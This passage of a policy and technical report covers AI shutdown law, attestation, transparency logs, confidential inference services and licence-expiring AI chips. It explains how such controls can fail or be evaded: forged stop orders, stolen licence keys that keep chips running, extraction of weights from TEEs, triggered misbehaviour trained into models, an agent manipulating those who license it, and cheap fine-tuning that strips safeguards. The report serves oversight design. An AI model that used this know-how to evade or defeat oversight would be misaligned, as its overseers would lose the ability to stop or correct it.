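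In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Their article for the legal site Lawfare is about lawmakers' proposals in general, and the text of the Kill Switch Act is clearer on some of these questions than on others.

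It is fairly clear that the homeland security secretary decides. The secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and the president can dismiss all three. In terms of threshold approval, which requires several key holders to agree, this is close to letting one act alone. The British system at least requires a judge's approval beforehand, although the public can't see the result.

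It is less certain what the order would shut off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern for businesses that a full shutdown would affect every product built on the model. When the department writes its rules, the bill requires it to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version. The bill does not require the department to try those steps first. "Proportionate" action is also not limited to stopping things, so an order to modify a model might be lawful.

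The triggers are both too broad and too narrow. Unintended harm counts only above ten deaths or $100 million, but concealment and unintended goals have no minimum. AI models often do things their developers did not intend, so a secretary who wanted a pretext could probably find one. The triggers are too narrow because the incident must already have happened. If a model were helping someone plan an attack exactly as that person asked, the department might have no power to act until people had died. Broadband Breakfast points out that even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

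A better definition could fix some of this, but a government can't stop a system quickly and also hold a full hearing first. One compromise would let an emergency order take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. Orders under the Kill Switch Act take effect at once but have no expiry date, and the company has to go to court to challenge them.

### Whether the laws protect the switch

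The laws and orders described above protect the power they create or use to very different degrees:

| Law or order | What it makes or would make the vendor do | Protection against theft or abuse |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Apple, 2016 | Sign software to weaken one phone's lock | Software tied to one phone; Apple could keep it on its premises |
| British notice to Apple | Maintain the ability to read users' data | A judge approves it in advance; the Act allows security requirements, but the notice is secret |
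| US export directive, June 2026 | Deny foreign nationals access without a licence | None known |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Be able to stop the system, and do so when ordered | Court review afterwards; no duty to secure the switch |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Be able to shut down models it controls | Reasonable security for the model, even against sophisticated attackers |
| EU AI Act | Build in a stop for operators; correct or recall faulty systems | High-risk systems must resist tampering; the largest general-purpose models need adequate security |

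SB 1047 and the EU AI Act come closest to securing the command that stops a model, but both protect the model rather than the command. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance", which might cover a forged stop command. This requirement takes effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed duties.

The Kill Switch Act is the weakest on this point, although it focuses the most on shutdown. It requires CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could recommend separate keys or approval by several people. But it doesn't require CISA to include such measures or companies to adopt them. Its list of reportable incidents includes interference with a legitimate shutdown but not an illegitimate shutdown. If an intruder used the switch to turn off a model that hospitals relied on, the company might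 not have to report it under the bill unless the intrusion also met another of the bill's reporting criteria.

The bill also does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers the year before in response to forged emergency requests that appeared to come from police. An employee who receives a shutdown order will be under pressure to act before verifying it, because ignoring it could bring a fine of $20 million a day. The department could sign its orders digitally, which would stop an impostor but not an official who misuses the real key.

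## Attestation and public logs of what is running

A vendor that receives a secret order can patch a hosted model overnight, and its customers probably won't notice. Attestation and transparency logs make such a patch harder to hide. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets anyone check which software versions a vendor has released. Customers who use both can refuse to send data to a machine unless its attested software appears in the log.

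### How a machine shows what it is running

Attestation begins when the machine starts. Code built into the hardware computes the hash of the first program before running it, that program does the same for the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. The hardware combines these hashes into a single value called the measurement. At each step, it appends the next program's hash to the current measurement and hashes the result to get the new one. A change to any program, or to the order in which they start, therefore changes the final value. Software can add to the measurement but can't clear it without restarting the machine.

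A customer's device then checks the machine before sending it any data:

1. The device sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine's hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the machine has just created. The signing key sits inside the chip, and the chip maker vouches for it.
3. The device checks the signature, looks for its random number and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
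4. If everything matches, the device encrypts its data with the public key from the report.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report produced before the attacker altered the machine. The public key must be in the signed report, because otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from an unaltered machine and attach their own key. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford University prototype that protected a conversation between a laptop and a model on an NVIDIA H100 chip in this way. The researchers had to write the software because no ready-made version existed.

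Some services have an outside company check their attestation reports. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses Intel's verification service to confirm that a report is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to the machine, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel also makes many of the processors that produce these reports, and in those cases it is checking reports from its own chips.

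Somebody also has to examine the versions on the approved list. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, recommends letting every party read the source code of the program that handles the data. But a party that builds the program alone could add something the others never saw. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Each party builds its own copy and compares it with the published one. SolarWinds similarly began comparing three builds after its breach, but it runs all three itself, so its customers still have to trust the company.

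### Trusted execution environments

Attestation would be little use if the machine's owner could read its memory after the check. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that separates the program inside it from everything else, including the operating system. The hardware encrypts or isolates the program's memory and switches off the debugging tools engineers normally use to watch a program run.

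Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. MIRI is interested in TEEs partly for monitoring AI development, and governments might use them to check compliance with a treaty on AI computing.

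AI models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, and data could leak as it moves between these and the main processor. NVIDIA therefore built trusted execution environment (TEE) features into its H100 chip, which can receive encrypted data and decrypt it in its own protected memory. The GPU also produces an attestation report about its internal software and settings, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The customer needs valid reports from both the main processor and the GPU.

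Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design did not cover the connections between GPUs, although the largest models need many GPUs working together. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, would extend the protection to the whole rack, including these connections.

A TEE protects a system from being read or changed, but not from being shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud provider's staff usually have administrative controls that can shut down or reconfigure a customer's machines, even when they cannot see inside them. An intruder who gained these controls could turn off a model running in a sound TEE, but could not read its users' conversations or secretly alter the program.

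### Releasing the weights to approved machines

A vendor can also use attestation to protect its weights from the owner of the machine that runs them. It stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the machine obtains the key like this:

1. The program in the TEE opens a secure connection to the key server.
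2. It sends an attestation report that contains a new public key.
3. The key server checks the report against its list of approved programs.
4. If the program is on the list, the server encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Someone who copies the encrypted file cannot run the model, and neither can the machine's owner if they replace the approved program with their own. The paper suggests vendors could use this to install models on customers' premises without sharing the weights.

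Whoever controls the key server can also stop the model by refusing to release the key, but a model already running has its weights in memory, so it keeps going until it restarts or has to load them again. The vendor can correct the system more precisely by removing one faulty version of the program from the list and leaving the others. It has to remove versions with known security flaws anyway, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can run a flawed version still on the list to get at the weights.

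Adding a program to the list is more dangerous than removing one. Someone who can edit the list can approve a program of their own, have the server release the key to it and copy the weights. Threshold approval would therefore suit additions better than removals, which may be urgent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server, and the choice determines who has these powers:

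| Where the key server is | Who can stop the model by withholding the key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With the cloud provider that runs the model | The vendor and the cloud provider | Someone who takes over the vendor's cloud account can edit the list |
| On the vendor's own machine | The vendor | The vendor has to build it securely and protect its connection to the model |
| Inside the TEE | Nobody outside, although the machine's owner can still switch it off | It is hard to build, and some TEEs cannot store the key when the power is off |

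According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require the last arrangement, because the key never leaves protected hardware. That arrangement also leaves the vendor without this way to stop the model, so a vendor that wants to protect its weights from the most capable thieves may have to give up some of its ability to correct the model.

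The paper also suggests keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to load, which gives intruders fewer chances to request the key. But if a power cut restarts a hospital's machines at night, the model stays off until somebody connects the key server. At a site with no outside connection, the key server has to be on the premises, so its local administrators hold the power to stop the model, even if the contract gives that power to the vendor.

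### How a public log exposes a secret patch

An approved list doesn't protect a customer if the vendor can quietly change it for that customer alone. Suppose a government orders a vendor to supply one law firm with a version that copies the firm's prompts. The vendor signs the altered version and adds it to the firm's list, so every attestation check succeeds. A transparency log closes this gap if the firm's devices also reject any version that isn't in the log.

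The idea comes from the web, where browsers use certificates to confirm that a site is genuine. An issuer may make a mistake or let an intruder obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Laurie's internet standard for Certificate Transparency describes public, append-only logs of certificates, where a bank can look for certificates it never requested.

Such a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This root hash depends on all the entries, so nobody can alter or remove an old one without changing the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

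A device can confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest by using an inclusion proof, which contains one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. The device hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, and continues upwards until it reaches the root. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels, so its inclusion proofs contain 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. The device can use a similar calculation to check that a newer root contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

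In the law firm's case, the vendor has to log the altered version before the firm's devices will accept it. Anyone watching the log can see a version that the vendor never announced and ask what it is for. The program the FBI sought from Apple in 2016 would have faced the same obstacle if iPhones had accepted only logged software. The Update Framework's version numbers help a customer spot an old release, but they don't show whether other customers are getting the same release.

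The log is most useful when all customers run the same version. If a vendor makes hundreds of versions a week for individual customers, nobody will notice one more. A vendor that wants outsiders to trust its log therefore has a reason to limit customisation, or to keep customers' settings separate from the software it logs.

### Witnesses

The operator of a log could cheat by showing the law firm a log that contains the altered version and showing everyone else a log without it. Both logs would have valid signatures and inclusion proofs, so nobody could detect the difference by looking at only one. Apple forbids this for the certificate logs that its devices accept, but somebody has to compare what different parties see to catch a violation. A draft internet standard from the IETF addresses the same problem in messaging apps by letting users confirm that they see the same record of everyone's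 keys.

Independent witnesses can do the comparison. Each witness stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking that entries have been added to the log but none changed or removed. Devices accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta et al., 2016) proposed this for software updates and other important signed statements, and showed a prototype in which more than 8,000 witnesses could sign in under two seconds.

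Requiring more witness signatures makes it harder for the operator to get devices to accept two conflicting logs. Suppose there are five witnesses. If devices require two signatures, the operator can show one log to two witnesses and a different one to another two, and all four will sign honestly. If devices require three, the two logs need six signatures between them, so at least one witness has to break the rules by signing both. If devices require four, at least three witnesses have to sign both. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. But with a higher requirement, it also takes fewer unreachable witnesses to delay a correction, as with the threshold approval of updates.

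This design also addresses coerced signing. A government can order a vendor to sign an altered version in secret, but customers' devices will reject it until the witnesses have signed to confirm that it is in the public log. If the witnesses are in several countries, the government cannot easily order all of them to keep quiet. The witnesses do not need to understand or approve the update.

Devices can check the witnesses' signatures without an internet connection, because the signatures arrive with the update. Syta and colleagues intended this to protect users whose connection an attacker controls. It would also suit an AI system on an isolated network. Staff who carry in a new model could check that the vendor had published the same version to everyone. They would not know about a newer version that nobody had brought in.

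### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the models need to read a request unencrypted to answer it, so Apple could not simply use the end-to-end encryption that protects iMessage. Instead, the user's device encrypts each request for particular machines that have passed attestation. The machines delete the data after answering.

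#### No privileged access

Apple's staff cannot log in to a PCC machine while it is running, even in an emergency. Apple left out the remote shell, which administrators use to type commands on a distant server, along with debugging tools and general-purpose logs. Only performance and error measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. Apple was concerned that an administrator repairing a fault might accidentally copy private data, and that criminals often steal administrators' passwords to get this kind of access. The intruders at Viasat and in the telephone companies benefited from the kind of powerful administrator accounts that PCC is meant to do without.

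The rule also makes some corrections harder. If a PCC machine gives strange answers, an engineer cannot inspect it to see why or install a repair while it runs. Apple has to sign new software, add it to the log and restart the machine with it. Apple also cannot search old requests for signs of misuse, because none remain. Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days for that purpose, and no vendor can do this and make Apple's promise. An automatic filter could still block dangerous requests inside the protected machine, but the vendor would learn little about who was sending them.

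#### No targeting of individual users

Apple also wanted to prevent an attacker who captured a few machines from using them against a chosen person. This could be someone with the skill to open a server and defeat its hardware protections. PCC therefore hides the user's identity from the part of the system that assigns requests to machines:

- Requests carry no personal information that this part of the system can read.
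- A single-use credential shows that a request comes from a legitimate user without showing which one.
- A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
- The device encrypts the request for only a small group of machines, which the system selects without knowing whose request it is.

Under this rule, an attacker who wants one person's data has to capture much of the system and hope that the person's request reaches a captured machine, which makes discovery more likely. The security company Trail of Bits, in its early assessment *PCC* (2024), called the rule a really interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning, and noted that it also reduces the damage from hardware leaks.

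The same precaution helps against a legal order to read one person's requests, which Apple cannot easily carry out if it does not know which machine will receive them. A government would have to demand a change to the whole service, and that change would appear in the log.

#### What outsiders can inspect

Apple records the measurement of all PCC software in a public log, and users' devices send data only to machines whose measurement matches an entry. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or as soon as relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can examine the software on their own Macs and earn rewards for finding serious flaws. Apple (2026) published an audit report on its controls over preparing the machines for service, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

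Outsiders can see at once that a new version exists, but under the 90-day limit they might have to wait that long to find out what it does. A malicious version could do a lot of harm in that time. Apple also publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out the rest from the compiled programs, which takes more skill and time.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. Attestation must use hardware from at least two independent suppliers wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. An attacker who forged Intel's attestation, for example, would also need to defeat the other supplier's. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a preview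 period that summer. Google supplies the buildings and could switch the machines off, but users' devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple therefore keeps the power to change the system and can still be ordered to use that power.

### Google, Cohere and Anthropic

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says in a technical brief that only attested programs run on the trusted machines and that administrators cannot get into them. The machines also check each other's attestation before exchanging data, which matters because a large model runs on many machines at once. Google describes the protection on its TPUs as "comparable to a typical TEE".

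Before the service launched, Google hired a security company, NCC Group (2025), to test it. NCC Group spent 85 person-days examining the overall design, the attestation, the software log and the relay that hides users' IP addresses. But Google makes the chips, runs the data centres and trains the model, so its users rely on one company for things that Apple now divides among several. Google still lists further transparency for outsiders as future work.

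In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) reports that since September neither Cohere nor the cloud provider should be able to see business customers' data on the encrypted version of Cohere's service. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or export anything. Researchers are also working on versions that any company could use, such as *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system for running language models in widely available trusted execution environments (TEEs).

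Anthropic has no public service comparable to PCC, but it has been working on related problems. Its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs described a design, and in October 2026 the company reported a working prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models exchange with its internal systems, which has already revealed one extremely rare, harmless error. Anthropic calls the project "inference verification". It dropped the earlier name, "provable inference", because it suggested too narrow an approach. MIRI points out that a full cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer is possible but would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

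The prototype could help Anthropic discover that an intruder or insider has swapped its weights. It provides a different kind of assurance from PCC's, because Anthropic checks its own systems and customers have to trust what it reports. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

In the same month, Anthropic took over the staff of Opaque, a company that develops TEE software for AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, calls this an acquisition. But 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, writes that Opaque's team is joining Anthropic and Opaque is closing down. Opaque had been working on ways to verify what AI agents do, so Anthropic may intend to offer customers something similar.

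| System | Hardware | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Apple's chips; since 2026 also Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware | A public log, and the software itself within 90 days |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs | Attestation, and NCC Group's report |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Processors with TEEs, such as Intel's or AMD's | Attestation through Intel; the software once Cohere publishes it |
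| Anthropic's inference verification | Anthropic's existing servers | Only what Anthropic reports |

### Known software may still be harmful

A valid attestation report lets a customer check which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. SolarWinds' malicious releases would have passed attestation because they were the official version. They would also have appeared in a public log, where they would have looked like ordinary updates.

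AI models are harder to inspect than ordinary programs. An expert who reads a program may find code that copies data to a stranger, but nobody can reliably find a tendency to give slanted advice by reading billions of weights. A vendor under orders could also train a model to misbehave only when it recognises a particular customer's documents, then send that model to every customer. The log would show the same version for everyone, so no one would have reason to ask about it.

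The attestation report may not identify the weights. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE starts a general program that loads whichever model it receives, so the program's measurement stays the same when the vendor swaps models. Customers who care which model they are using also need the system to check and report the hash of the weights. Apple's PCC applies the same integrity protection to its model files as to its code.

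Customers may also misunderstand what they have been promised. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that people were more comfortable sharing personal data with a service that was more open about its workings, but that some had mistaken ideas about what the openness meant. A company could win trust by publishing a log that hardly anyone examines.

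### A log does not block an order

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that in such a system nobody can use a subpoena to obtain users' queries from the provider. This is true of past queries, which the provider never had. But a government may be able to order the provider to release a new version that stores future queries, much as Britain required Apple to maintain its ability to read backups. A public log would not stop the provider from obeying, but it would reveal the new version, so customers could leave before it read anything.

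A public log doesn't hinder a government that doesn't mind publicity. Anthropic announced the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it arrived, so a log would have added little. Logs help most against governments and intruders that need secrecy, but their value depends on whether customers, courts or legislators act on what they find in them. A hospital that cannot operate without its model may have to accept an update even after seeing a suspicious log entry.

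### Trust in the chip maker

Customers who rely on attestation no longer have to trust everyone who runs the machine, but they have to trust the company that made its chips. Anyone who obtains the chip maker's signing keys can produce false reports that look genuine. A thief could use one to get a key server to release a model's weights to an unprotected machine.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments (TEEs). In autumn 2025, university teams published attacks on Intel and AMD hardware that let someone with physical access to a server intercept data travelling between the processor and its memory. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In January 2026, other researchers published a flaw in AMD processors that lets someone with full administrative control of the host computer interfere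 with a protected virtual machine. AMD issued fixes.

The need for physical access gives much more reassurance in a well-guarded data centre than on a customer's premises. If a vendor uses a TEE to keep its weights from the customer, the possible thief owns the building and can work on the server undisturbed. This also weakens a stop that depends on attested key release, because a customer who extracts the weights once can run the model without contacting the key server again. These measures therefore protect better against outside intruders than against a determined and well-funded operator.

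Apple requires two independent suppliers, which reduces the danger from a flaw or stolen key at one of them. This helps less against government orders, because Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Apple are all American companies, and the US government could order several of them to help produce a false report. Foreign customers could insist that witnesses in other countries watch the log, but they have no comparable choice of suppliers for the most capable AI chips.

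## AI chips that stop without a current licence

A vendor can stop a model by withholding the key that decrypts its weights, but only until someone extracts the weights. A chip could require a licence to run, which is a signed permission that expires unless someone renews it. Without a current licence, the chip would stop running any model, including a stolen copy.

### Why the chip has to stop by default

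A stop command works only if it reaches the chip, and Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send one to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A thief would try to keep a stolen chip in such a place, and so might an operator who wanted to keep a recalled model running.

A chip with an expiring licence runs only while that licence is current. The authoriser, who issues the licences, can stop the chip by not issuing a new one. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Shielding the chip from outside signals does not keep it running, because the shielding also blocks the next licence.

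If a chip stops without a current licence, an attacker can shut down a healthy system by cutting the connection it needs to renew. Software that stops when it gets no fresh updates has the same weakness. Expiring licences therefore reduce the risk that a system keeps running when it should stop, but increase the risk that it stops when nothing is wrong.

The authoriser need not be the vendor that trained the model. Petrie leaves the choice open and mentions national regulators or a group of countries with an agreement. A chip without a licence stops running every program, so a vendor could use licences to correct its own model only if it was the authoriser or had the authoriser's help.

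### How Petrie's design works

Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and each needs its own licence:

1. The block generates a random number, called the challenge.
2. The chip's owner passes the challenge to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that challenge with its private key.
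4. The owner returns the licence, and the block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

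The challenge stops the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To estimate the chance that a new challenge matches one the authoriser has already licensed, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences. The paper's footnote gives 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected figure and 1 in 10²⁵ with the footnote's, so it is negligible either way, as Petrie concludes.

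Most of each block's circuitry checks signatures. A compact circuit for this needs about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add the usual protections against tampering, but blocks twice that size would still use only about 1%.

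### One hour or three days

Suppose a licence lasts *T* hours and the chip renews it every *r* hours, before it expires. If the authoriser decides to stop the chip, the chip keeps running for between *T* − *r* and *T* hours, depending on when it last renewed. It runs for just as long if the connection fails, because it can't distinguish a refusal from an outage. Each extra hour of protection against outages therefore also delays a stop by an hour.

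| | One-hour licence | Three-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a stop | 1 hour | 72 hours |
| Longest outage the system survives | 1 hour | 72 hours |
| Renewals a year | 8,760 | About 122 |
| Signatures per second, for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each | About 280,000 | About 3,900 |

One-hour licences are better if a model is doing serious damage, although even an hour may be too slow. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of machines in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. But with one-hour licences, if the authoriser's servers failed for two hours, every chip that depended on them would stop, including those in hospitals. Three-day licences would have outlasted the two working days a locksmith needed to open ICANN's jammed safe, but they would also let a dangerous model run for up to three more days.

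The licence period also affects how well the authoriser can protect its key. Several key holders can't meet every hour, so hourly licences need keys that stay online, like The Update Framework's timestamp key. Three-day licences might give people time to approve each round, but people would have to do so about thirty times as often as ICANN's card holders meet.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, but his design measures the allowance in operations rather than hours. At a quarter of full speed, a chip would take twelve days to use up a three-day allowance, so the authoriser could wait much longer than planned for it to stop. A power cut ends the licence early, because the allowance resets to zero when the chip restarts. If a storm cut off both power and communications, the chips would stay off until new licences arrived, even if the old ones had two days left.

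A longer licence gives little protection against a deliberate refusal. In June 2026 the US government kept Fable 5 restricted for 18 days. If the government ordered an authoriser to withhold licences for that long, operators with three-day licences would have at most three days to find an alternative.

### Stolen, destroyed and unreachable keys

Someone who steals a key that signs stop commands can shut systems down. A stolen licence key does the reverse. The thief can issue unlimited licences and keep chips running against the authoriser's wishes, but can't stop anyone else's chip, because the authoriser's own licences remain valid. To cause a false stop, an attacker has to destroy the key or prevent licences from reaching the chips. Petrie proposes remedies for each case:

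| What happens to the key | Effect on the chips | Petrie's remedies | Cost of the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | They can run without the authoriser's consent | Approval by several parties; tamper-resistant storage; different keys for different batches of chips | Renewals take longer and there are more keys to guard |
| Destroyed | They stop permanently when their allowance runs out | Encrypted backups in several places | Each backup gives thieves another target |
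| Unreachable | They stop until the authoriser can issue licences again | Licences that last for days; satellite links; storage devices carried by hand | A deliberate stop takes longer |

Threshold approval helps protect against the destruction of signing keys as well as their theft. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker would have to destroy three holders' keys to stop new licences from being issued.

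It would be hard to recover from a theft of the private key, because the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the circuit. This prevents an intruder from replacing the public key with their own, but it also prevents the authoriser from replacing it after a theft, as The Update Framework's root list allows. In Petrie's design, the thief's licences would keep working on the affected chips for as long as the chips lasted. The same problem would arise if mathematicians or quantum computers broke the signature method. Petrie therefore suggests giving each chip several kinds of block that rely on different methods, including some that use no cryptography.

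Expiring licences can work at an isolated site, but staff have to carry challenges out as well as licences in. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data. At 16 bytes per challenge, that is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. A site that handles secrets may forbid even a small outgoing file of random-looking numbers, because nobody can tell by inspection whether it hides encrypted data.

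### Rules set by an owner or a group of states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adaptable scheme called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. This processor could report what the chip has done without revealing the details, for example that nobody used it to train a model above a certain size. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence only for very large computations.

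The chip's owner alone could set these rules, or a quorum of states could, with a minimum number of governments having to agree. No outsider gains control if the owner sets them. A quorum would prevent a single government from changing the rules by giving an order to one company. Key holders who share an employer are vulnerable to such an order, and this is their main weakness.

When a quorum has to approve every licence, however, governments can stop the chips by refusing. Ansari describes the proposal as requiring approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments. If five governments all have to approve a renewal, any one of them can stop the chips. If three approvals are enough, three governments have to refuse. A unanimity rule protects well against misuse of a power to change a system, but it makes the power to stop a system through expiring licences very easy to misuse.

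FlexHEG could also require regular updates, perhaps every three months. If the guarantee processor missed one, it would block the chip. Whoever set the rules could change this interval. The updates would repair security flaws, but whoever controlled them could also install new rules, which the operator could refuse only by losing the use of the chip. The processor handles all the chip's data, so a malicious update might read it too. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that outsiders can check it. Petrie's separate security blocks would be safer in this respect because they are fixed circuits, on which nobody can install new software, though somebody who captured the authoriser could still stop the chips.

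Petrie and colleagues also describe how a developer could place its model on another country's chips, giving that country private and irrevocable access without letting it copy the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. The country would not have to fear being cut off, but the developer could not withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

The people an AI system affects could decide on its licence instead. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that supporters and opponents of a deployed AI agent each pledge amounts of a special currency at regular intervals. The agent's computing licence continues only if support exceeds opposition by a set margin and the agent stays within certified safety limits. To give many small pledges more weight than one large one, the scheme adds the square roots of the pledges on each side and squares the result. Five supporters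 who pledge 4 units each therefore count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 counts for 36. The paper restricts the scheme to reversible harm. The main problem it leaves open is that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

### What is deployable now

In a 2024 Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed AI chips with renewable licences. According to Ansari, they estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanism, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. RAND described a related scheme, "offline licensing", in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. RAND compared it to an Intel product that unlocks processor features.

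Based on the CNAS estimate, a programme started now would reach wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie earlier proposed a quicker version that uses the security hardware in existing chips, but he thinks skilled attackers might defeat it by breaking it at a single point.

In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rated each by how close it was to use. These are the ratings that matter most for stopping a deployed system:

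| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Suspending a cloud customer; export controls; inspecting data centres |
| Near term | Checking a chip's location with software; keeping a register of chips |
| Needs research and development | Off-switches inside chips; disabling chips remotely |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties have signed |

Today's mechanisms therefore work at the cloud company or the border. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, but neither it nor the chip maker has a proven way to stop a chip smuggled into a private building. Ansari puts off-switches in the third group because they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He rates remote disabling one step lower, as speculative, when he considers whether countries would accept it.

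Location checks are closer to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, could cover the chips that need checking.

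On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export-control checks. It will require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not which building it is in.

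Ansari describes a step beyond tracking called region locking, in which a chip that can't verify its location switches off some of its functions. A location check would then work like an expiring licence, and losing contact with the servers could disable the chip.

### Open-weight models

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, governments should focus on the chips that run open models instead of relying on limits to the models' release. In his view, restrictions alone push users towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and unsupervised copies, and hurt countries that can't afford to train their own models.

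Gomes adds that restricting downloads would leave one of the main dangers in place, because customers can also remove a closed model's safeguards if the vendor lets them retrain it. He cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But the vendor of a closed model, unlike the publisher of an open one, can withdraw the retraining service or delete the altered version.

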